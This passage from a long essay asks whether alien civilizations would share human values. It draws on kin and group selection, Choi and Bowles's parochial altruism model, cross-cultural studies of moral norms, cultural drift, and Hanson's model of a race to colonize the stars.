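They also point to eusocial animals such as honeybees. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilized eggs, which makes full sisters more closely related (3/4) than mothers and daughters (1/2). Biologists once thought this explained why so many of these insects are eusocial. But termites and some shrimps, beetles and mole-rats are eusocial without this system, while about 70,000 species of parasitic wasps and their relatives have it and none is eusocial. Clones are as closely related as animals can be, yet the only major clonal group known to have become eusocial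 is the gall-making aphids.

Nowak and colleagues think the decisive condition for eusociality was a nest that took a lot of work to build, was easy to defend and was close to food. They see close relatedness as a result of eusociality, not its cause, because the colony became a family when offspring stayed to help.

In 2011 more than 130 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* arguing that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection and has made many successful predictions, including about how insects divide their investment between sons and daughters. Van Veelen finds that the claim to generality is correct, since Hamilton's rule always holds if researchers define costs and benefits by fitting a straight line to fitness data. But more complicated rules that fit curves or interactions are just as general, and only a rule that matches the biology explains why a trait spread. Allen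 (2025) adds in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that such fitting starts from a change researchers already know, so it yields no new predictions about whether cooperation will evolve.

Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help an individual receives from others. Wild and West reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) that this measure alone does not predict the direction of selection. They argue that its supporters misread Hamilton as removing every effect of the social environment, when he removed only those that set one individual's surroundings apart from the average. They also warn against counting the same offspring twice, once for the helper and once for the animal it helped, because this makes helping look more advantageous than it is.

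Little of this affects predictions about alien values. Both sides accept that selection can produce extreme altruism, and Nowak and colleagues themselves prove that the two methods agree wherever inclusive fitness applies. The disagreement about nests matters more, because we would predict altruism from how aliens mate and reproduce if high relatedness drives it, but from where they live and what they eat if defensible nests do. Even then, most colonies would consist of families, so the two accounts would often predict loyalty to the same individuals.

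The dispute is also more about behaviour than motives, which may be partly due to chance rather than selection. For example, *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers whether Nowak's five mechanisms apply to tumour cells, which presumably have no motives.

### Cooperation on other planets

Natural selection requires only inheritance, variation and differences in success that depend on that variation, so it can happen without DNA and on planets unlike ours. An alien with anything like limbs, senses or a metabolism would almost certainly have evolved by natural selection or been designed by beings that had.

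On Earth, complex life arose partly through major transitions in evolution. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines these as events in which independent individuals formed a group that became a new kind of individual. Related cells formed multicellular bodies, and related insects formed eusocial colonies. In another transition, one cell engulfed an unrelated cell, whose descendants now supply most of our cells' energy.

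These transitions require the parts to have almost no conflicting interests. A body that grows from a single fertilized egg meets this condition because its cells carry the same genes. Unrelated partners can meet it if neither can reproduce without the other. Complex aliens would probably also consist of parts within parts, with mechanisms at each level that prevent conflict. Some planets might have had more transitions than ours, producing societies made up of colonies that could not survive alone.

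But we can infer little about how an alien treats its neighbours from the cooperation of its cells. Tigers live mostly alone, yet their cells cooperate as closely as those of marmosets, which live in groups. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* notes that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions, counted the change from primate to human societies as one. Human societies are much looser than bodies, however. People's interests often conflict, and people can leave one society and have children in another, whereas a liver cell cannot leave its body to reproduce in another.

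The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum makes a more direct case in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that evolution is a universal law like gravity, so we can learn about life elsewhere by studying animals on Earth. His main evidence is convergent evolution. He expects kin selection to produce at least some cooperation on any planet where animals have relatives.

That prediction is probably true, but it rules out little. Hamilton's rule applies to cod as much as to any other animal, yet cod abandon their eggs, because they can rarely do much for their kin without sacrificing too much future reproduction. Kin selection produces a lot of help only where relatives live close together and can benefit each other greatly. We can make a more useful prediction about technological species alone. Since they need widespread cooperation, we would expect their members to keep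 track of favours and care about reputation.

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller have applied similar reasoning to the psychology of extraterrestrials. They expect intelligent species to face some of the same problems, such as how to search for things, what to avoid and how to signal to others. They also expect the solutions to leave traces in how these species later think. If they are right, aliens might feel something like disgust or enjoy showing off, but we can't infer from this what would disgust them or whom they would want to impress.

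### The same forces and hostility to outsiders

Group selection favours whatever helps one group do better than another, which can include killing the other group's members. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated how a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group might have evolved together with hostility to outsiders, a combination they call parochial altruism.

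Their model has twenty groups, each with 26 members of a single generation. One hypothetical gene determines whether a member is an altruist, and another determines whether they are parochial or tolerant, so there are four types. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* sets out the steps of the simulation, in which everyone begins as a tolerant non-altruist.

Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which is split among all 26 group members, so each altruist gets back less than a tenth of what it gives up. Every group also meets another group each generation. If the meeting is peaceful, tolerant members gain 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026. Parochial members, who are hostile to other groups, gain nothing. So selection within a group works against both altruism and hostility.

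Meetings between groups turn hostile more often when either group has many parochial members. If 90% of each group is tolerant, the chance of hostility is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Only parochial altruists fight, and a hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other are fighters, the chance of war is 20%. If they go to war, the stronger group wins 60% of the time and the rest are draws. About 14% of the fighters on both sides die. After a defeat, half of the weaker group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

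Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, about 85% were altruists and about 85% were parochial. Two-thirds of the population were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the second, only about 15% had each trait, parochial altruists made up 4%, and 24% of meetings were hostile. The population occasionally switched between them, and the shift from the second, more peaceful state to the first could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

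Parochial altruists would have had more offspring if they had switched to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that their group would lose a war. They succeeded anyway because evenly matched groups seldom fought. Most wars were between a group with many parochial altruists and a group with fewer, so when parochial altruists won, most of the benefit went to other parochial altruists.

Tolerant altruists, who help their own group without hating others, were rare in both states. In the peaceful state, groups got along because their members profited from trade and few were willing to die for their group. If alien history followed this model, a civilization might consist of devoted patriots or of peaceful traders who would not sacrifice much for anyone. Humans would probably hope for tolerant altruists instead.

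The model does not show that altruism needs war, because Choi and Bowles left out other ways altruism can spread. In their model, groups are large, mating and migration are random, and altruistic groups can grow only by conquest. In a species whose members lived among close relatives, altruism could spread without fighting. Higher migration and larger groups made the model's groups more alike, which reduced both the number of parochial altruists and the deaths from war. Species whose members often moved between groups or lived in large ones might therefore be less warlike than our ancestors.

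How well the model fits those ancestors depends on how often they fought. In its warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate more than three times as high, based on archaeological finds and studies of recent foragers. Later evidence is mixed. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reviewed lethal violence in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that most of it came from accidents, personal quarrels, family disputes and executions within the group, not from war. In 2016 Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues described the remains of at least 27 people who died about 10,000 years ago at Nataruk in Kenya, many with injuries that suggest a massacre. The true rate might be high enough for the model or well below it, because one massacre does not establish a rate and recent foragers may not live as people did in the Ice Age.

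Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the two genes exist. They show that a warlike predisposition, if humans have one, could have evolved together with altruism. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave more to members of their own language group, and when someone treated a member of their group meanly, they punished an outsider much more harshly than an insider. These results fit Choi and Bowles's account, but culture could produce the same pattern.

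Cooperation within an alien species is therefore poor evidence of goodwill beyond it. But a civilization might have widened its idea of who counts as a member to include its whole planet, as some humans hope to do. Choi and Bowles note that teaching and other social experience can readily redirect human hostility toward outsiders, and sometimes override it, so what a civilization teaches its young could matter as much as how its ancestors fought.

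## The view that cultural selection carries civilizations towards shared norms

People learn norms from one another, and a norm can spread through a large population much faster than a gene. The habits and beliefs that people copy most become common. Genetic group selection probably cannot explain why people in cities of millions mostly keep their promises to strangers, but many anthropologists think cultural evolution can. If cultural evolution happens in every species whose members learn from one another, and tends to favour the same norms, civilizations that began with different instincts could still end up with similar values.

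### How a norm spreads

People often imitate the successful. A young hunter who wants to be like the best hunter in camp cannot tell which habits make the man a good hunter, so he may copy how the man shares meat as well as how he makes arrows. A norm can spread this way because it helps people succeed, or only because successful people happen to follow it.

People also copy the majority. Suppose each newcomer to a village watches three people at random and adopts the norm that at least two of them follow. If a share p of the village follows a norm now, the share in the next round is

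p′ = 3p² − 2p³

A village that starts at 60% reaches 65% after one round and 97% after five. A neighbouring village that starts at 40% falls to 3% after five rounds.

Selection among groups works only if the groups differ, and conformity makes them differ. Relatedness r, measured as it was for groups of cooperators, rises from 0.04 to 0.89 in this example. Migration keeps the genes of neighbouring groups similar, but it has less effect on norms if migrants adopt local customs. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that about 8% of the variation in survey answers about values lay between neighbouring countries, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation.

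Cultural group selection can then spread the norms of the more successful groups. Conquest does this slowly. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals if it spread only when groups were destroyed. Imitation is faster because groups can change their norms without being destroyed. Japan took much of its new constitution from Prussia within a few decades of opening to the West. By comparison, a gene that gives its carriers 1% more children takes about 900 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a population, which for humans is more than 20,000 years.

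Norms can extend cooperation to strangers because people punish those who break them. If a person loses 1 unit by helping a stranger and is penalized 3 units for refusing, the person does better by helping, even if the two never meet again. But the same penalty would enforce any other rule that people lose 1 unit by following, including a harmful one. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Punishment therefore makes many norms stable, and societies will converge only if competition and imitation keep favouring the same ones.

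### Problems that every society has to solve

Riché argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that cultural selection would probably carry civilizations towards shared norms, because any civilization faces scarcity and gains from dividing up work. He lists several resulting economic problems that norms can help solve.

The first is public goods, such as a flood barrier, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help to build them. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, describe a game with the same structure. Players pay into a common fund, the experimenter increases it by half or doubles it, and all players share it equally. With four players and a doubled fund, each unit a player pays in returns only half a unit to that player. Students who play once give about half their money on average, but when the same group plays repeatedly,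 contributions fall towards zero. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions rose instead when players could pay to fine those who gave little. Riché expects most civilizations to develop norms that reward contributors and punish free riders.

Delegation creates another problem, because a merchant who hires a captain knows far less than the captain about what happened at sea. Where people value honesty and accountability, merchants can spend less on supervision and risk more on distant voyages. Riché also mentions repeated dealings, which favour conditional cooperation and so might lead to norms of reciprocity, fairness and proportional punishment.

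Riché thinks game theory would limit which norms can be stable in any species, but it limits them only slightly. Under the folk theorem, patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than they would be alone. Suppose two classes can produce 10 units together, and each would get 1 unit by itself. An even split can be stable, but so can one that gives the upper class 8.5 and the lower class 1.5. An alien society would therefore need some way to share the gains from cooperation, but it could use a caste system to do so.

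*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* goes further than Riché. The essay is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. It imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question. They know only the question and the pressures of survival and growth that shape successful civilizations. One reader objected to the supposedly universal answer that openness to new ideas is good. Personality researchers find that openness to experience is a consistent trait mainly in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. People who try to guess what all intelligent beings would agree on may end up describing their own culture.

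### Seven rules in sixty societies

Anthropologists have tested whether human societies share moral norms. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, drew seven kinds of cooperation from game theory and predicted that people everywhere would consider each one good. They read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world. The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance.

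*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count listed words such as "clan" and "fealty". The table gives the share of societies in which each method detected each value.

| Value | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, read by computer | All 256, read by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
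| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the computer's list) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division of disputed goods | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The computer counts are much less reliable than the human readings. In the 60 societies, readers found 138 paragraphs that praised helping family. The computer flagged 579, but only 110 of those were correct. The larger study therefore adds less to the evidence than its size suggests.

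The first study's near-unanimous result is also partly due to its method. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and English speakers rarely use these phrases for things they disapprove of. Curry and colleagues also expect people to condemn one kind of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one, which makes counterexamples hard to recognise. Alfano and colleagues found accounts of the !Kung of southern Africa, who saw no value in fighting and whose heroes were healers, and of Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. They interpret such cases as conflicts among the seven values, which is plausible for the Bedouin but less so for the !Kung.

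In comments published with the study of 60 societies, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralize sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added that some norms make almost everyone worse off, and gave the example of people who would starve rather than eat a cow. Curry and colleagues replied that many such rules may serve cooperation, for instance by preventing disease or conflict over mates, but conceded that the theory might not explain every rule.

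Even if all societies hold the seven values, they may rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, but they had the impression that some societies ranked family above group and others did the reverse. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, which used moral dilemmas to test when people would sacrifice one life to save several. The 70,000 responses followed the same general pattern in every country, but the strength of the preferences varied a lot.

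The seven values also provide little guidance on how to treat outsiders. The coding instructions listed favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as examples of helping the group, and defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A species could hold all seven values and still see foreigners as legitimate targets, as the Bedouin saw their enemies' cattle.

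### Fairness to strangers

Experiments give better evidence about how people treat strangers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and neither gets anything if the second player rejects the offer. A selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. Among students, the average offer is usually between 40% and 45% of the sum, and offers of 20% are rejected about half the time.

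Henrich (2000) ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and a comparison group in Los Angeles. The Machiguenga offered 26% of the money on average and rejected only one of 21 offers. Twelve field researchers then ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to one another and played for substantial sums. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, offered 40% in a large camp and 27% in small ones. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each catch by strict rules, offered more than half.

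Henrich and colleagues found that none of the 15 societies behaved as the selfish model predicts. Play was more generous where people bought and sold more in markets and where everyday work depended more on cooperation, and these two factors explained much of the difference between societies. A player's own sex, age or wealth did not consistently predict play. This suggests that players followed the norms of their group, but 15 societies are too few to establish the cause, and fair-minded people might also find it easier to build markets.

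If trading in markets does make people fairer to strangers, that favours convergence, because a technological civilization would probably need trade between strangers. But the norm, like reciprocity, may not extend to those who have nothing to offer in return.

### War, large states and moralizing gods

War may have spread norms that hold large societies together. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map divided into squares. Each farming community could hold "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help large groups stay together. Communities tended to lose these traits because they were burdensome to maintain, but states with more of them were more likely to win wars and less likely to break up. Conquered communities sometimes adopted the winners'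 traits. Military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, spread outwards from the steppe and made war more intense.

The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states existed. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%. This is good evidence that intense war helped to create large states, but weaker evidence about their values, because the simulation did not specify the content of its ultrasocial traits. Any norm that kept a large army together would have served equally well, whether the people living under it were citizens or serfs.

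Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing is one candidate for a shared norm. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, believers cheat strangers less because they think a god is watching, so societies with such beliefs can grow larger. In 2019 a team led by Harvey Whitehouse and including Peter Turchin reported the opposite order in *Nature*, with moralizing gods appearing only after societies had grown to about a million people. The team used records on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*.

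*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the database listed the presence of moralizing gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations (61%), and that the earlier analysis had counted all of these as absences. Most came from smaller societies, often without writing. In the data for Hawaii, for example, moralizing gods appeared only once Europeans had arrived and written about them. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance of such gods back by a century in each region, the result reversed and the gods came before the largest increases in complexity. Using their own models, they estimated that the beliefs probably began roughly 950 years before the first record.

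Whitehouse's team retracted the paper. Their corrected and expanded analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing religion. Turchin, in *Big Gods and Big Societies*, argues that farming and warfare promoted both large societies and moralizing religion, which would explain why they occur together even if neither causes the other. He rejects criticism of his statistics, arguing that a cause must come before its effect, so data ordered in time can rule out some theories.

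That principle is sound, but it requires reliable dates. Writing and large states often developed together, so scholars are most likely to lack evidence of religious belief for the small, early societies that would settle the question. The order therefore remains uncertain. Moralizing religion seems common in large farming societies, and on either account this is partly because of pressures that many human societies shared.

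### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris makes the broadest case for such pressures in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He thinks biological evolution gave all humans some core concerns, such as fairness and love, and that the way a society gets its energy determines how people interpret those concerns. The table gives the attitudes he considers typical of each kind of society and its rough energy use per person, including food, fuel and materials.

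| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories | 10,000 to 30,000 | Up to about 230,000 |
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Inequality between men and women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Sometimes acceptable | Less acceptable | Bad |

Morris argues that "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers move often, own little and can walk away from a bully, so they gain little from hierarchy. Farming ties people to land and favours societies that can organise heavy labour, collect taxes and defend stores of grain. Farmers who accepted kings and masters therefore outcompeted those who did not, Morris argues. Industrial economies do better with educated workers who choose their jobs and spend their wages, which favours more equality.

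The pattern has exceptions. Classical Athens lived mostly by farming, and its male citizens governed as equals, though they also kept many slaves. The word counts by Alfano and colleagues only partly fit Morris's account. Accounts of intensive farmers use family words nearly twice as often as accounts of hunter-gatherers, but words about deference are most common in accounts of commercial economies, where Morris would expect less deference. These differences are small and the method is crude, so they are weak evidence either way.

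Morris's thesis could imply either more or less equality in a society where machines do the work. If prosperity makes people egalitarian, machine labour should strengthen equality by making everyone richer. If people gained rights mainly because the economy needed their labour, machines would remove that reason, and competition might favour societies that spend little on people. Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can grow rich without much help from their citizens. Many of the richest are monarchies with few political freedoms, which supports the second possibility. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so norms can outlast the conditions that first rewarded them.

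On Morris's account, alien civilizations at the same stage of energy use would resemble one another, but a civilization might change its values several times before it reached the stars. The values common to industrial societies would then be a poor guide to those of societies with superintelligence.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that economic development alone brings about even widely shared moral changes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he asks whether slavery would have ended if history had gone slightly differently. Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and few people had called for its complete abolition. MacAskill traces the successful abolition campaign largely to a small number of eighteenth-century Quakers, including Benjamin Lay.

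MacAskill, drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, argues that slavery was still profitable when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, which counts against the economic explanation that abolition came because slavery had become unprofitable. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slaveholders 20 million pounds, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The Dutch had one of the most commercial economies in Europe but only a weak abolitionist movement, and they kept slavery in their colonies until 1863.

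MacAskill does not claim that slavery would certainly have survived without the Quakers. Enslaved people also fought against it, most successfully in Haiti, and someone else might have started a similar campaign later. Morris could argue that industry would eventually have made free labour more productive than slave labour. But industry does not rule slavery out, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had industrial economies and used forced labour on a huge scale.

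Almost every country now forbids slavery by law, but much of this agreement may come from a single origin rather than from independent convergence. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to give up the slave trade, and later campaigners built on the same abolitionist movement. Competition can spread one society's norm across a planet even if hardly any other society would have invented it, and a different norm might have spread on another planet.

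### When selection weakens

The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection on the deepest norms of human societies has recently become too weak to guide those norms. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he argues that cultural evolution works well when there are many different cultures, failing ones disappear or change, and conditions do not shift too fast. A few centuries ago the world had many thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed the less successful ones. Today a few large cultures have absorbed most of them, and their elites increasingly share one set of values. Wealth and peace also let a society survive long with norms that would once have ruined it.

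A simple model shows why this might matter. Let x be the distance between a culture's norms and those that would serve it best. In each generation, chance moves the norms by a random amount e with a typical size of σ, and selection removes a fraction s of the existing distance:

x′ = (1 − s)x + e

When s is 0.1, the typical distance settles at about 2.3σ. When s is 0.01, it settles at about 7σ, and with no selection it keeps growing. Norms in this model can drift far even though no one chose their direction.

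Hanson distinguishes norms that a whole society shares from the practices of firms, which still compete and fail in large numbers. His main example of drift is low fertility. Women in most rich countries now have too few children to replace the population. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to grow until they replace the dominant culture.

Low fertility is not a clear case of drift, though. If norms had changed at random and independently in each country, birth rates should have risen in some and fallen in others, but they have fallen in almost every country that has become rich. This suggests a common cause, such as contraception or the cost of raising children in cities. Hanson could reply that these countries now share so much of their culture that they drift together. If he is right, the fact that they share a norm is not evidence that selection favoured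 it.

Drift would make alien values harder to predict even if selection had once made them similar. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* lists drift as one speculative reason why a peaceful, slow-growing civilization might lose the ability to reach space. A civilization might also build superintelligence before it suffered the consequences of its errors. If value lock-in followed, the civilization could keep whatever norms it had at the time.

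### How many independent cases Earth provides

In 1889 Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs that some of the societies might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If every pair of n societies has a correlation of ρ, the sample gives about as much information about their average as a smaller number of independent societies:

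n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between societies is only 0.1, 60 societies provide about as much evidence as 9 independent ones, and 256 provide about as much as 10. Curry and colleagues chose their 60 societies to reduce this problem but acknowledge that they did not eliminate it.

The history of the Americas comes closer to an independent trial. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago and had almost no contact with the rest of the world for most of the time since. Yet when the Spanish arrived in Mexico in 1519, they found cities, kings, priests, markets, taxes and slaves. Farming and states had developed separately there and led to many of the same institutions. This supports the claim that similar conditions push human societies towards similar values, such as obedience to rulers, as well as similar technology.

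The Aztecs and the Spanish were still members of one species. Both had long childhoods, lived in families and cared what others thought of them, so we cannot infer from their agreement how intelligent bees or octopuses would run a state. For values that rest mainly on human biology, all of Earth's societies count as a single case. Cultural differences, such as those in how societies play the ultimatum game, are more informative because shared biology cannot explain them. But they show only how human minds respond to markets or shared work.

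Other animals can help show whether a norm comes from the situation or from human biology. Curry and colleagues note that deferring to whoever possessed something first is widespread in nature. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight, and the newcomer usually gives way to the male already there. If a fight would do each more harm than the patch is worth, each does best to follow the same rule as its rival. That explains why a species would have some rule for settling ownership, but a rule that the owner gives way to the newcomer would prevent fights equally well. A Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, seems to follow that rule. When a stranger enters an occupied hiding place, the owner leaves and looks for another.

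## The view that competition favours expansion and wears other values away

An ownership rule can prevent fights among neighbours who see one another and expect the rule to hold. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce on unclaimed stars, because the ships racing towards them would travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how settlers would behave if every star went to whoever arrived first, and concluded that after enough generations, those at the frontier would mainly value whatever kept them there.

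A year earlier, in *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants would want what we want. He wrote that if they did, we would probably approve of how they used their wealth and power. His frontier model gives a reason to doubt that they would want the same things, and later writers have extended the argument to competition on a single planet and between civilizations.

### A race for unclaimed stars

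In the model, a small craft called a seed lands at a star or some other concentrated source of matter and energy. It builds a colony there, and the colony later launches more seeds. Some fail on the way, for instance by hitting dust. The colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to build, and how far and how fast to send them. In simplified form, the expected number of seeds that arrive is

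G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

where R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A(x) is the number that must set out for one to survive a flight of length x.

The table shows an invented case in which seeds fly at half the speed of light, half of them fail every 10 light-years, and the colony's growth slows after 40 years. The average speed includes the time spent at the star.

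| Years at the star | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light-years) | Seeds that survive | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 16 | 40 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 64 | 60 | 1 | 0.32 |

Colonists who launch 16 seeds over a short distance leave the most offspring, but their descendants advance the most slowly. Colonists who send 16 seeds twice as far each have only one surviving offspring, but their descendants reach the empty stars first. Hanson concludes from this trade-off that, at any stable frontier, only one seed from each colony survives on average. If more survived, some colonists could sacrifice the surplus for speed, and their descendants would become the new frontier.

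Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* describes the same pressure more simply. Settlers who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered by others.

This view holds only if settlers differ in how they colonize, their descendants resemble them, each colony is free to act on its own preferences, and the race to colonize lasts for many generations. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that rival waves of settlement start far away. A strong government could prevent the race by making all settlers alike, but only if it acted early. Once enough different settlers were moving away fast enough, its threats and rewards could no longer reach them.

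Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, estimated at least a 5% chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That makes the scenario worth studying, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that most civilizations will end up like this.

### Patience, risk and the desire for descendants

Hanson's model predicts that once the frontier has settled into a steady advance, colonists would care as much about having a colony there a million years from now as about having one there today. A person who discounts the future by 2% a year gives a benefit a thousand years away about one four-hundred-millionth of the weight of the same benefit today. But when a star no longer supported fast growth, the same colonists would quickly use up what they could and leave, whatever happened to the place afterwards.

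The prediction about risk has a weaker basis, because Hanson builds it into his assumptions. He assumes that colonists care only about their average number of successful offspring, reasoning that chance losses even out across a wide frontier. For example, a risky type of seed might give a colony three successful offspring half the time and none otherwise, while a safe type always gives one. If each colony's luck is independent, a thousand risk-takers will have about 1,500 offspring and a thousand cautious colonies will have 1,000. But if all the risk-takers share the same luck, perhaps because their seeds share a flaw, they have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten generations.

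We should therefore expect frontier settlers to accept local dangers but avoid those that could strike everyone at once. Hanson adds that settlers who had fallen behind would seek risky ways to go faster, since nothing safer could return them to the front.

These predictions are about behaviour, which several motives could produce. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, also predicts a motive. He thinks that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they "simply value more descendants". Human desires have led to reproduction less reliably since contraception arrived. An agent with an explicit desire for descendants could work out how to have them even in conditions its ancestors never met.

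This is a good reason to expect selection to favour explicit reasoning about reproduction, but a weaker reason to expect reproduction to become a final value, because an agent might pursue descendants just as deliberately as a means to something else. Carl Shulman has argued that civilizations that wanted to fill space with happy people would expand almost as fast as those that wanted only to expand.

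Hanson expects his prediction to hold in almost any society, including one where a world government decides who may reproduce. Selection there would favour people who were good at winning the government's approval. He also warns against mistaking the spread of a habit for evolutionary success. A person might persuade millions of others to wear purple, but the fashion will eventually lose its promoters if whatever led that person to promote it leaves fewer descendants than its rivals.

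### The settlers who stay behind

If settlers have filled a sphere, the frontier is a thin shell, and the outermost 1% of the radius contains only about 3% of the volume. Weighted by resources, the values of those who live behind the frontier therefore matter far more than the values of those who expand it fastest.

In Hanson's original model, colonists who fall behind the front keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after it. He compares the result to a forest after a wildfire, where the kindling is gone but the slow-burning trunks are mostly untouched. Large amounts of starlight and other resources would remain unused because they could not support fast enough growth. The model therefore does not imply that the race would consume most of the universe's resources, although the paper's title suggests it would. Hanson does not estimate the share that would be consumed.

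In his later chapter, Hanson adds that a colony could leave a few settlers at each star with almost no loss of speed, so competition would select only weakly against doing so. The settlers could then develop the star and hold it, since he assumes that invaders from another star would lose more than they gained. He calls the settlers' strategies "somewhat arbitrary", because little selection would have shaped the decision to stay.

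This seriously limits the view that competition wears other values away, because most of the resources might belong to people whose way of life competition had barely tested. They would still descend from winners of the race, however, and might inherit much from them. Hanson leaves open how selection among the settled stars would later change these descendants.

### Competition without leaving the planet

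In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger for minds that stay on their home planet. He imagined a society of digital minds that can copy and edit themselves. These minds might find it more efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized software, until the economy contained plenty of intelligence but nobody conscious.

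Bostrom also considers a world in which the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans may enjoy humour, art and play partly because these activities once displayed people's abilities to mates and allies. Digital workers could prove their abilities through direct tests instead. If minds that never rested could make ten copies in the time others made nine, they would outnumber the others by nearly 200 to 1 after fifty rounds of copying.

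Both scenarios assume that the things we value are a net disadvantage in competition. But even a digital mind may need at least a little leisure to do creative work. Consciousness may also be hard to remove. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests that any intelligent agent able to model itself and the world might be conscious, but he regards the question as open.

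Values can also erode without any births or deaths. AI companies in a race have a strong incentive to neglect safety when caution slows them down. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that competition can likewise lead people to sacrifice any human value that reduces performance, and calls this value erosion. His examples from today's global economy include privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. Decision-makers may give these things up even though they still care about them. Dafoe later told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that once one group adopts an advantageous practice, others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

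Farming may have spread this way. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity as a whole.

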